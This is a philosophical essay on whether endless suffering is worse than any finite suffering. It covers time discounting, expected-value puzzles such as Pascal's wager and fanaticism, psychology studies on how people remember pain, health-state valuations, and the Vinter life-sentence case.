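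The same shift affects the value of rescue. If an endless torment adds one unit of suffering each year, the suffering still ahead always counts for 100 units, so a rescuer in year 10,000 has as much reason to act as one in the first year. This is an advantage over capping the badness of a life, which makes a late release almost worthless. But someone deciding in the first year whether to arrange that later rescue would value it at 100 × e^(−100) units, which is practically nothing.

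Greaves also reports Cowen's argument that discounting conflicts with the Pareto principle for persons. In a version about suffering, Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would contain slightly more pain in the next, and nobody else's life would differ. Living later is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else, but someone who discounts later suffering may still rank it as the better outcome.

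Koopmans favoured testing ethical principles by what they imply in a range of plausible worlds, rather than treating any of them as beyond question from the start. This method counts heavily against discounting suffering at a substantial rate.

### Psychological connection and memory

Other reasons for giving later pain less weight rest on a person's psychological links to their future self rather than on the pain's date. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as links of memory, intention and character. These links usually weaken over time, so it might be rational to care less about one's distant future. Jeff McMahan developed a similar idea, the *time-relative interest*, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). On his account, the strength of someone's present interest in avoiding a future pain depends on how bad the pain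 would be and how closely they are linked to their future self who will feel it.

Suppose a woman's links to her future self halve in strength every fifty years, and her concern for that self weakens with them. If she faces endless torment at one unit of suffering a year, her present interest in escaping it is worth about 72 units, even though the total suffering is endless. After a thousand years, her original self's concern has fallen to about a millionth of its initial strength, but the person in torment then suffers as much as ever and has her own interest of 72 units in escaping what lies ahead. A rescuer has no reason to count her pain at a millionth of its weight. Weak links make the pain less bad *for the earlier self*, but they don't make it less bad when it comes or less likely to come.

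If the psychological links between earlier and later selves eventually disappear, endless torment is more like the suffering of a series of short-lived people. The amount of suffering is the same, but nobody undergoes all of it in the sense that matters to Parfit. That weakens any argument that endless suffering is special because one person bears it all. The loss of these links also makes the suffering harder to defeat, because a later self with almost no link to the victim may be unable to give the victim's suffering a meaning.

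Forgetting weakens these links, and it can also change what the suffering is like. Someone who forgets each day of torment by the next can't be worn down by the memory of earlier days, and may not know how long it has lasted. Forgetting reduces the pain only if it makes each day hurt less. The torment is then less bad because it is less intense, which could also happen in a week of torment.

In Parfit's best-known case about pain, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. He either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it today. He hopes it was the ten hours, as most people would. But the longer operation would still be worse for him, and a surgeon choosing between them in advance should choose the shorter one.

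### Suffering that is certain to end

Sidgwick allowed one exception to his rule, because effects on later people are more uncertain. Discounting for this reason adjusts only for the probability that the suffering occurs. If a sufferer faces a constant *hazard rate* of 1 per cent a year, the rate at which those still suffering are released, the chance of still suffering after *t* years is e^(−0.01*t*). At one unit of suffering a year, the expected total is 100 units, which is also what pure discounting at the same rate gives for endless suffering.

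However, the figures mean different things. After 500 years about one sufferer in 148 is still in torment, and for that person the pain is as bad as on the first day. If we learn that the release mechanism has broken and the torment will never end, the expected total becomes infinite. A pure discounter at 1 per cent already assumed the torment would never end and still counted it as 100 units.

Now suppose the yearly chance of release falls from 1/2 in the first year to 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The chance of still suffering after *t* years is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(1 + *t*). Half of all sufferers go free within a year, and the chance of still suffering is one in ten after nine years and one in a million after 999,999 years. Because this chance approaches zero, the suffering is certain to end in the usual sense (probability 1).

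But the *expected* length of the suffering is infinite. If we treat time as continuous, the first *T* years contribute ln(1 + *T*) years to it, which grows without limit as *T* increases. The contribution is 4.6 years for the first century, 13.8 for the first million years and 27.6 for the first trillion.

Someone who only wants to minimise expected suffering would therefore choose a guaranteed trillion years of torment over this lottery, even though the lottery offers an even chance of release within a year and only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting a trillion years. They would rank the lottery as worse than any of its possible outcomes, since every possible term is finite. Ord notes that infinite expected values break a version of the *sure-thing principle*, which forbids valuing a gamble above all its possible outcomes. His best guess is that we must give up that version in infinite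 cases. If we instead ignored chances below one in a million, the expected length would fall to about 13 or 14 years.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, separate ranking such gambles from ranking outcomes that are themselves infinite, though they see parallels between the two problems. The distinction matters here because uncertainty alone can make the expected length infinite. Suppose the chance of release is the same every year, and we think every value between zero and 10 per cent equally likely. Any particular value above zero gives a finite expected length, but the average over all the possible values is infinite because the lowest ones give such long terms.

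A torment either ends or does not, so the line between endless and finite suffering is sharp for outcomes, but it is a poor guide to expected badness. Suffering that is certain to end can have an infinite expected total, and endless suffering can have a finite one if it fades fast enough. In Ord's hyperreal numbers, the expected length of the 1/(1 + *t*) lottery is about log(ω), which is infinitely smaller than the expected length of even a one-in-a-trillion chance of constant, endless torment. But both are infinite, so anyone who gives endless torment priority over finite harms because its expected total is infinite must give the lottery the same priority.

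Observation may also fail to show whether a torment could be endless. If the yearly chances of release were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, release would be possible every year, but half of all sufferers would never be released. A process could follow the earlier sequence of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on for a million years, then switch to the squares of those chances. About one sufferer in a million would then remain in torment for ever, but records of releases from the first million years could not distinguish this process from one that is certain to free everyone.

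## Choosing when endless suffering is only a small chance

A choice between two options can test the claim that any chance of endless suffering outweighs any finite harm (the any-probability claim). Under option A, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone suffers one unit a year forever. Option B cuts that chance to one in ten billion but is certain to cause a trillion units of suffering. If a year of agony is 1,000 units, a trillion units is a million people in agony for a thousand years each.

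The standard way to compare risky options is by *expected value*, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. The answer here depends on the number we give to endless suffering:

| Value of endless suffering | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary minus infinity** | −∞ | −∞ | No verdict |
| **Hyperreal, −ω** | −ω/10^9 | −ω/10^10 − 10^12 | B |
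| **Capped at −10^15** | −10^6 | −10^5 − 10^12 | A |

With ordinary infinity, B's benefit makes no difference to the calculation. With hyperreal values, B is infinitely better than A, and would still be better if it caused 10^100 units of suffering or if the endless suffering were only a slight itch. With the cap, B prevents 900,000 expected units of suffering but causes a trillion, so A is far better.

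### Paralysis and fanaticism

Ordinary infinity leads to what Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls *infinitarian paralysis*. He considers a world that contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, none smaller than some fixed size, and he thinks modern cosmology makes it likely that we live in such a world. Our acts add or remove finite amounts of good and bad, which in standard arithmetic leaves the infinite totals unchanged, so ending world hunger and causing a famine come out morally equivalent. Even a small probability that the world is infinite in this way has the same result. Similarly, if every act carries some remote chance of causing endless suffering, every act has an expected value of minus infinity.

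A better ranking of infinite outcomes isn't enough for decisions under risk. Bostrom points out that we also need to know *how much* worse one outcome is than another, which hyperreal values can represent. Suppose a woman will suffer endlessly whatever we do. We can either spare her 2 units of pain for certain or take a gamble that would spare her 3 units but has probability *p* of sparing her none. The infinite parts cancel when we compare the options, so the gamble is better if *p* is below one-third, just as it would be if her suffering were finite.

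But the infinite parts cancel only when the chance of endless suffering is exactly the same under both options. If the chances differ at all, that difference outweighs any finite gain or loss. Using hyperreal numbers therefore removes the paralysis but leads to fanaticism about even the smallest difference in risk.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) argued that if there is any chance that God exists and rewards believers with infinite happiness, then believing has infinite expected value, while not believing has only finite value. If we replace the reward with endless torment for unbelief, the wager becomes an instance of the any-probability claim.

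Alan Hájek developed a reply in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), building on earlier work by Duff. Instead of simply believing, someone could adopt a *mixed strategy*, such as rolling a die and believing only if it lands on six. One-sixth of infinity is infinity, so rolling the die has the same expected value as believing. The same is true of anything else that leaves some chance of ending up a believer, so the wager no longer gives a reason to choose belief. By the same reasoning, tossing a coin between A and B would be as good as choosing B.

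*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* argues that this move does not defeat Pascal's case, partly because someone who rolls a three still faces the wager and has as much reason to accept it as before.

Hyperreal values give a more direct answer because, as Ord points out, they make a one-in-a-million chance of the wager worth only a millionth as much as the wager itself. However, Pascal wrote that adding a unit to infinity doesn't increase it, and Hájek takes him to mean that salvation is the best thing possible. In the hyperreal numbers, ω + 1 is greater than ω, so there is no best possible reward and no worst possible torment. Using them therefore defends a wager rather different from Pascal's. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) proposes measuring utilities relative to one another instead.

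### Pascal's mugging

Very large finite stakes cause similar trouble. In *Pascal's mugging*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, an unarmed mugger gets what he wants by making the stakes large enough. Suppose he threatens to torture someone unless you hand over your wallet, and you put the chance that he can do it at one in 10^24. He then threatens 10^30 years of torture. The expected harm is now a million years of torture, so it seems you should pay.

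One answer is that larger threats are less believable. If your confidence in a threat of *N* years never exceeds 1/*N*², the expected harm is at most 1/*N* of a year, so the mugger weakens his threat by making it larger. This is reasonable for muggers, but it doesn't help with A and B, where the probabilities are part of the example. If we replace the endless suffering with a finite torment of 10^22 units, the expected suffering is 10^13 units under A and 2 × 10^12 under B. B comes out better again, although it means agony for a million people, and this time all the suffering is finite.

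You could dismiss an *endless* threat in the same way only if you gave it a probability that was zero or infinitely small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions the reply that one may rationally give God's existence an infinitely small, or infinitesimal, probability. At a probability of 1/ω, endless suffering at one unit a year has an expected total of 1 unit, which is easy to outweigh. But ordinary evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a finite number, which leaves infinitely small odds infinitely small. Someone who started with this probability could never raise it to even one in a trillion, whatever ordinary evidence they saw.

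### Reckless, timid or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on expected values either. In its opening story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and its owner dies that night.

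They note that the same puzzle arises for years of suffering. Here is one such chain:

| Step | Years of torment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1,000 | 1 |
| **1** | 10,000 | 0.999 |
| **2** | 100,000 | 0.998 |
| **1,000** | 10^1,003 | 0.37 |
| **50,000** | 10^50,003 | Below 10^−21 |

Each step seems worse than the one before, because the torment lasts ten times as long and is hardly less likely. Yet the last step, which almost certainly involves no suffering, seems far better than a thousand years of certain torment. Suppose you start at step 50,000 and the devil offers to take you back one step at a time. Each trade shortens the possible torment by nine-tenths but makes it very slightly more likely. If you accept every trade, you exchange near-certain safety for a thousand years of torment.

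There are three ways to respond:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the whole chain, and ranks a thousand years of certain torment above a minute chance of something long enough.
- A *timid* theory rejects at least one step. At that point, making the torment slightly less likely matters so much that no increase in its length could outweigh it.
- An *intransitive* theory accepts every step but denies that the last prospect is worse than the first.

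This argument resembles the small-steps argument about intensity but is harder to resist. A defender of lexical priority can say that pain becomes unbearable at some level of intensity, but Beckstead and Thomas observe that probability has no comparable natural boundary between high and low.

Recklessness about finite suffering leads to the any-probability claim. On a reckless theory, a certain thousand years of torment is less bad than a one-in-a-billion chance of some longer, finite period of the same torment. By the same-intensity claim, endless torment is worse than that longer period, so a one-in-a-billion chance of endless torment is at least as bad as the same chance of the longer period. It is therefore worse than the certain thousand years. The same reasoning applies to any chance of endless torment and any finite length.

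The conclusion extends to cases like A and B, where both options carry some risk. If we ignore B's cost in the one case in ten billion where the torment happens under both options, the two are equally bad in that case. In all other cases, A carries a small chance of endless torment and B a certain finite harm, so the any-probability claim favours B. Since B is no worse in the first case and better in all the others, it seems that B must be better overall.

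### Capping how bad an outcome can be

If we compare options by expected value, we can avoid recklessness about suffering only by limiting how bad finite suffering can be. Risk aversion doesn't help. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, adjusts the weight of each probability to reflect a person's attitude to risk. But it still multiplies an unlimited harm by a positive number, and a risk-averse person would give the worst outcome extra weight.

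Capping how much one person's suffering can count has strange effects when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose the cap is 10^15 units, and a coin toss decides what she suffers. One option gives her 10^15 years of torment at one unit a year if the coin lands heads, and a second of mild pain if it lands tails. The other gives her 10^80 years of the same torment on heads and nothing on tails. The cap makes the two torments equally bad, so we should choose the second option to avoid an even chance of a second of mild pain. Beckstead and Thomas describe a parallel case about happiness, and they consider such extreme risk-seeking about very bad outcomes especially implausible. Like Parfit, they are also especially sceptical of limits on badness.

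The choice also depends on whether the cap applies to all the suffering in the world or to each life. If it applies to all the suffering in the world, our choices depend on events we can't affect. Enough suffering in distant galaxies would bring the total close to the cap, and preventing a famine here would then achieve almost nothing. A cap on each life avoids this, but then the risks to different people add up. If option A exposed about 1.2 million people to the same one-in-a-billion chance, B would be better even with a cap of 10^15 units on each life.

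Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timid theories, which doesn't assume a cap. Suppose a machine has a one-in-ten chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. We modify it so that, when it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving only 999. That seems a clear improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the first, although it is slightly less likely to save anyone. A timid theory must deny this conclusion in some cases of the same form.

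Someone who finds a cap plausible may still be unable to avoid B. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that there is a cap and 1 per cent confident that suffering adds up without limit. If you weigh moral theories as you weigh possible outcomes, the uncapped theory determines your choice, because 1 per cent of an unlimited stake is unlimited. Beckstead and Thomas derive this result from the axioms of expected utility theory and the assumption that you shouldn't go against what all the theories agree on. You could avoid it by acting only on the theory you find most likely, as Gustafsson and Torpman propose, but then a rival theory in which you have 49 per cent confidence may have no effect on your choice.

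### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response puts no limit on how bad an outcome can be, but ignores outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, called it *Nicolausian discounting* after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in a letter of 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero. If the threshold is one in a million, the risks under A and B both count as zero and only B's cost remains, so A is the better choice.

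The simplest version of this rule depends on how finely we describe outcomes. A 50% chance of ten years' torment is well above any threshold. But those ten years could happen in a trillion slightly different ways, each with a probability below one in a million. If we ignored every one of them, we would ignore the torment altogether.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with *tail discounting*, which applies the threshold to the extremes of the range of outcomes. An outcome belongs to the bad tail if the chance of something at least that bad is below the threshold. We compare options without their tails, and use the tails only to break ties. This solves the problem of description, but small differences in probability near the threshold become enormously important. With a threshold of one in a million, a chance of endless torment just below the threshold matters less than a chance of mild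 pain just above it. If the chance of endless torment rises to two in a million, it again outweighs every finite harm.

Thresholds also go wrong when many people make the same choice. If a billion people each choose option A, and each choice carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of endless torment, the chance that at least one endless torment results is about 63 per cent. Yet each person's own contribution to the risk is below the threshold.

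Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, raises a different problem: two probabilities can differ by a tiny amount even when neither is tiny. Suppose the chance of endless suffering is 30 per cent plus one in a billion under A, and 30 per cent plus one in ten billion under B. Both chances are above any reasonable threshold for ignoring them, so we must choose B whatever its other drawbacks, although it reduces the risk by exactly as much as before. Tarsney thinks nearly all practical cases are like this. A voter, for example, slightly changes a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. He connects his argument to earlier work by Petra Kosonen and Cibinel on tail discounting, and reports Cibinel's argument that Monton's approach can avoid fanaticism only by allowing circular preferences.

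Tiny changes in probability can also decide a choice when value is capped. Suppose the outcome will almost certainly be close to either the worst or the best possible. Making both slightly better adds very little value, because each is already near its limit, so a tiny shift in probability from the bad outcome to the good one can outweigh that guaranteed improvement.

Tarsney proves that no theory can fully satisfy our anti-fanatical intuitions if preferences never run in a circle, a weak dominance principle holds, and any outcome can be made better or worse. He concludes that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. A person may have no preference between A and B without regarding them as equally good. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, proposes setting formal decision theory aside where it leads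 to bad results. Both positions avoid the worst verdicts but give little help to someone who has to choose between A and B.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues in *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Some of the problems he describes are similar to those of timidity, such as rejecting attractive trade-offs and letting remote events, including events in ancient Egypt, affect what we should do now. Another is that someone who rejects fanaticism and doesn't know how much the ancient Egyptians suffered might rank option A above option B, even though she knows that any answer a historian could give would lead her to rank B above A. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the argument from remote events against later objections by Russell and Goodsell.

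Fanaticism has logical problems too. For any torment, a reckless theory implies that a half chance of some longer torment is worse than the certainty of the original. A quarter chance of some even longer torment is then worse than the certainty of the second, and so on. Beckstead and Thomas combine prospects of this kind into a single gamble, with a half chance of one length, a quarter chance of the next, and so on without end. Applied to suffering, this produces a gamble that is worse than each of its possible outcomes, all of which are finite. An infinite expected total can have the same effect, but this construction requires only recklessness and a plausible principle of dominance.

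A fanatic might never stop spending resources to reduce a risk. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can build a finite utopia or spend its resources on research into achieving infinite value. If its members are fanatical, they will choose the research and continue it as long as any doubt remains. A society that feared endless suffering could similarly spend everything on slightly reducing a one-in-a-trillion risk. Even when fanaticism supports sensible acts, the reasons are strange. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be that a longer life increases the chance of receiving infinite value, while lung cancer itself would be a minor consideration.

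Ord's best guess about the fanaticism of his own theory resembles Cowen and Parfit's reply about discounting. He suggests that morality can demand only so much, so B would be *better*, but choosing A may be permissible. This seems right if the chooser is the one who would suffer under B. It is less helpful if a million other people would suffer instead. We then have to ask whether we may impose their agony to reduce a tiny risk, and the verdict that B is better still counts in favour of doing so.

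### The any-intensity claim without the any-probability claim

We can say that endless suffering is worse than every finite torment and still prefer A. The relevant principle is *continuity*, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, continuity requires that some gamble between X and Z, with a small enough chance of Z, is better than getting Y for certain.

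The any-probability claim violates continuity, because it implies that a gamble between no suffering and endless suffering is worse than a trillion units of suffering for sure, however small the chance of endless suffering. The any-intensity claim doesn't violate continuity, because it compares only outcomes that are sure to happen. It doesn't specify how small a chance of endless suffering must be before we should risk it.

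We can keep both the any-intensity claim and continuity if the badness of suffering approaches a limit that only endless suffering reaches. We can reuse the formula that capped the badness of a life, with 10^15 in place of 1,000, and give endless suffering a badness of exactly 10^15. Endless suffering is then worse than any finite suffering, however intense. But a one-in-a-billion chance of it is only about as bad as a million units for certain, so A is better than B.

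As with any such cap, a long enough finite torment is almost as bad as an endless one (a torment of 10^18 units is already 99.9 per cent as bad). This combination is consistent, but it gives up the idea that endless suffering is *far* worse than any finite amount, which is probably what attracted people to the any-intensity claim.

If we instead give endless suffering its full hyperreal value and keep using expected value, we must drop continuity or restate it. Ord suggests we could allow infinitesimal probabilities. A chance of 10^12/(2ω) of endless suffering at one unit a year has an expected total of half a trillion units, which is less bad than a trillion units for certain. Continuity then holds in a weaker sense, but every ordinary probability of endless suffering still outweighs Y. A threshold would let us keep the infinite value and choose A, but we would no longer weight outcomes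 in proportion to their probabilities.

### If endless bliss is also possible

So far we have assumed that nothing infinitely good is at stake. Suppose B also lowers someone's chance of endless bliss, at one unit of happiness a year, from one in a billion to one in ten billion. With ordinary infinity, we again cannot rank A and B. With hyperreal values, the bliss and the suffering cancel exactly, and A is better because it avoids the trillion units of cost. Whatever B cost, A would be better if B lowered the chance of bliss slightly more, and B would be better if it lowered that chance slightly less.

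For anyone who adds up happiness and suffering on one scale, the claim that any chance of endless suffering outweighs every finite harm is false as a general rule. It fails when there is an equal chance of equally intense endless bliss. The reasoning behind the claim would also justify inflicting any finite amount of suffering for a tiny chance of endless bliss, so infinite totals alone don't give endless suffering a special status.

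We also can't assume that unknown risks and opportunities balance out. Critics of Pascal's wager imagine a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't, so an act that lowers the chance of endless torment on one hypothesis may raise it on another. It would be a coincidence if these chances cancelled exactly, and a difference of one in 10^40 is enough to determine which act is better. Beckstead and Thomas warn that we often can't tell how our acts affect such chances. We are then paralysed again, for a different reason, because only the infinite stakes matter and nobody knows which act improves the odds.

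One way to give suffering more weight is to count it as more intense than bliss. If torment is worth −1,000 units a year and bliss only +10, a one-in-a-billion chance of endless torment needs a one-in-ten-million chance of endless bliss to offset it. Suffering then weighs more, but still in proportion to its amount.

Adams's objection to setting one person's good against another's suffering gives a different kind of reason to doubt that a chance of bliss cancels a chance of torment. Even when one person faces both chances, only one outcome will happen, and if it is the torment, her life will contain none of the bliss that might have defeated it. But this reason applies equally to a trillion-year torment that lasts until death.

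A third view limits how good a life can be but not how bad, as the contrast between endless muzak and endless agony suggested. On this view, the chance of endless bliss no longer offsets the chance of endless torment, and the any-probability claim holds only for suffering. The view is also fanatical, since it implies that a person should refuse an otherwise certain eternity of bliss if it carried a one-in-10^40 chance of endless torment, and should accept a trillion years of agony to avoid that risk.

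## Experiments, surveys and real cases of open-ended suffering

The dispute over the any-intensity claim relies heavily on judgments about imagined suffering, such as a million years of agony or an itch that never stops. Psychologists have tested how people judge the length of real pain, but only over seconds and minutes. Health economists have asked people about bad states that last for years, and some prisoners serve sentences with no end in sight.

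### How people remember pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more.

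The students also reported their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged about 8.4 in both trials, and in the extra half-minute of the long trial it fell by an average of 2.7 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, five chose the long trial and six chose the short one. In a repeat of the experiment without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

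Six of the original students thought the long trial had been the shorter one, and nine noticed no difference. Even those who knew which was longer seem to have made little use of that when choosing. Students' choices correlated at 0.80 with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable, and at only 0.16 with which they thought had lasted longer. Kahneman and his colleagues explain this by the *peak-end rule*, the idea that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its last. The small effect of length on such memories is called *duration neglect*.

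Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that could take from a few minutes to over an hour. The total pain patients remembered correlated with how intense the pain was at its worst and during the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the final moments less painful (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale). These patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others. About 53 per cent of them returned for another colonoscopy over the following years, compared with 48 per cent of the others. The difference in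 return rates was statistically significant only after adjustment for the patients' medical history and findings.

The trial is better evidence about endings than about length, because procedures in the first group were only about a minute longer on average. Across individual patients in the trial, longer procedures were no milder on average, so they generally involved more total pain. Yet length correlated at only 0.10 with the discomfort that patients remembered, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.56 for the average pain.

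Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this kind of research. They found a strong peak-end effect (a correlation of 0.58), about as strong as the effect of the average over the whole experience. The effect of duration was "essentially nil".

These results concern how people remember pain, which can differ from how much they suffered. The students' hands hurt during the extra 30 seconds, and Kahneman and his colleagues regard the choice of the long trial as a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. If suffering were only as bad as people remember it, the results would cast doubt even on the same-intensity claim, because an hour of constant pain and a century of it have the same worst moment, last moment and average.

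The peak-end rule doesn't cover endless pain, because such pain has no last moment and nobody can look back on it once it is over. Even for finite pain, Kahneman and his colleagues acknowledge that length may matter when an episode lasts much longer than expected.

### When people do take length into account

People pay more attention to duration when they have to make a decision. Loewenstein and Ariely (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, played people 27 annoying high-pitched sounds that lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. They ran four experiments with the same sounds, but asked for a different type of judgment in each. The participants were students at Duke University in the first and last experiments and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the other two. The table gives the weight of each feature in those judgments, measured by standardised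 regression coefficients:

| Type of judgment | Worst moment | Last moment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating each sound alone** | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| **Naming a price for hearing it again** | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| **Rating it against a standard sound** | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| **Choosing between it and the standard** | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Length counted for more than twice as much in the last three experiments as in the first. Loewenstein and Ariely think that people who ignore length in a rating may be answering a sensible question. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, you don't call it better because you stayed two weeks. It is also useful to remember how bad something was separately from how long it lasted, since the next occasion may last longer.

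They also point out that preferring a longer pain doesn't prove that people neglect its length. Suppose someone's discomfort levels are 2, 5, 8 in one episode and 2, 5, 8, 4 in another. The second contains more pain, with a total of 19 rather than 15. But if this person judges how bad an episode was by adding the final change to the total, the first scores 15 + 3 = 18 and the second 19 − 4 = 15. The person prefers the second because it ends with an improvement, even though every moment of pain counts in full.

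People pay attention to duration when they compare options side by side with the lengths stated. Someone who weighs a million years of agony against an endless itch is making this kind of comparison, so we can't dismiss the usual verdict as duration neglect merely because patients forget how long a colonoscopy took.

However, people who notice the difference between 10 and 22.5 seconds may still be unable to weigh a trillion years. They may also combine length with intensity in the wrong way. If badness is intensity multiplied by duration, an extra minute of severe pain should matter much more than an extra minute of mild pain. Loewenstein and Ariely cite experiments by Schreiber and Kahneman in which longer unpleasant sounds seemed worse, but the extra length added about the same amount whatever the intensity. Someone who judged imagined torments this way would underestimate how much worse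 an extra century of agony is than an extra century of itching. That error would make the agony seem less bad, so it can't explain why most people rank the agony as worse than the itch.

### Maximal endurable time

Research on health finds a very different pattern, in which length matters more and more. In *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982) asked health professionals to imagine living in a given state of health for a fixed period. The longer the period or the worse the state, the more of them preferred immediate death. They seemed to have a *maximal endurable time* for each state, after which their attitude to further survival changed sharply.

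This conflicts with the usual method in health economics, which multiplies the quality of a state by the time spent in it. On that method, if a month in some state is better than death, ten years in it must be better still. A maximal endurable time requires the value of an extra month to change from positive to negative. If each of the first six months is worth +1 and each later month −1, the best length is six months. A year in the state is worth zero, the same as dying now, and anything longer is worse than dying now.

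Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, studied the reasoning behind such choices by interviewing 21 Australian adults in 2021 as they chose between imagined lives that differed in health and in length, from a few weeks to 20 years. Almost half showed signs of a maximal endurable time, meaning that they preferred a short period in a very bad state both to immediate death and to a longer period in that state. Some spoke of being able to "soldier on" for a while. The point at which more time became worse ranged from three months to two years.

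A sample of 21 is too small to show how common this attitude is. Most participants also valued the last weeks of life as a chance to say goodbye, put their affairs in order or pass on their computer passwords, so they might accept three weeks in a terrible state over immediate death without thinking that the state itself is better than death. *Immediate Death*, based on a general population sample in Trinidad and Tobago, supports this explanation. In its statistical model, people gave immediate death a value below zero, so they seemed to dislike dying at once more than having no further time.

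Another study, *The time horizon matters*, used the time trade-off, which asks how much healthy life would be as good as a longer life in worse health. On a scale where full health is worth 1 and death 0, 101 people valued a severe health state at 0.39 on average over ten years and at 0.33 over a longer period. So, on average, they valued each year in the state slightly less if the state lasted longer.

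If these attitudes are right, they count against discounting and caps on badness, both of which make later suffering matter less. But they don't show that length is bad in itself, because the later months may be worse due to what they contain. The same illness may hurt more in its second year than in its first because it has worn the person down, or the good things that made the first months worth having, such as farewells, may run out.

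People also reach the limit in these findings early. If someone's maximal endurable time is two years, ten years of torment would already be far beyond it, as would endless torment. The studies show no sign of a further limit beyond ten years that only endless suffering crosses, and they could hardly do so, since all the participants were imagining a human lifespan. Even within a lifespan, some of the Australians saw little difference between 15 and 18 years, and one called such periods "virtually the same". People who can't feel that difference are unlikely to have a reliable feeling for the difference between a trillion years and eternity.

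Participants in the health studies could always compare a bad state with death, and past a certain point they preferred death. Someone in endless torment could not escape by dying, but neither could a prisoner whose captors kept him alive and in pain for ten years.

### Surveys on suffering and happiness

Surveys have also asked how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. On average, participants thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy members to be good overall, so they gave suffering more weight than happiness but still let enough happiness outweigh it. This does not support lexical priority for suffering in general, but people might still give such priority to the most extreme suffering.

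In some of these experiments, people's judgments about populations resembled the cold-water choices. Participants preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else. Like the extra half-minute in the water, this improved the average but increased the total suffering. Participants gave more weight to the total when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect, which is some reason to think averaging is a quick habit of judgment rather than a considered view about what matters.

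Caviola and colleagues varied the number of happy and unhappy people but did not ask about suffering that never ends, and the health surveys did not cover it either. Researchers could ask one group what chance of a trillion years of torment they would accept to avoid a guaranteed year of it, and ask a second group the same question about endless torment. Anyone who believes the any-probability claim should accept no chance of endless torment. If both groups gave similar answers, they might regard the two torments as about equally bad, or they might be picturing "a very long time" in both cases. Researchers would need follow-up questions to tell these explanations apart, and even a clear result would show only what people believe about endless suffering.

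### Prison without a prospect of release

In *Vinter and Others v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of three murderers in England and Wales serving whole life orders, which are life sentences with no minimum term after which the prisoner can apply for release. The government could free them on compassionate grounds, but its published policy limited this to prisoners who were close to death or seriously incapacitated. The court's Grand Chamber held, by sixteen votes to one, that the sentences breached the ban on inhuman or degrading punishment.

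The court required a prospect of release and a review of whether there were still good grounds for detention. It did not object to the length of the sentences, and it accepted that a state may keep a dangerous prisoner locked up until he dies. It also held that a prisoner need not serve many years before complaining, because a sentence with no possibility of review is unlawful from the day a judge imposes it. So two prisoners could each spend forty years in prison and die there, and only the one who never had a chance of review would have been held under an unlawful sentence.

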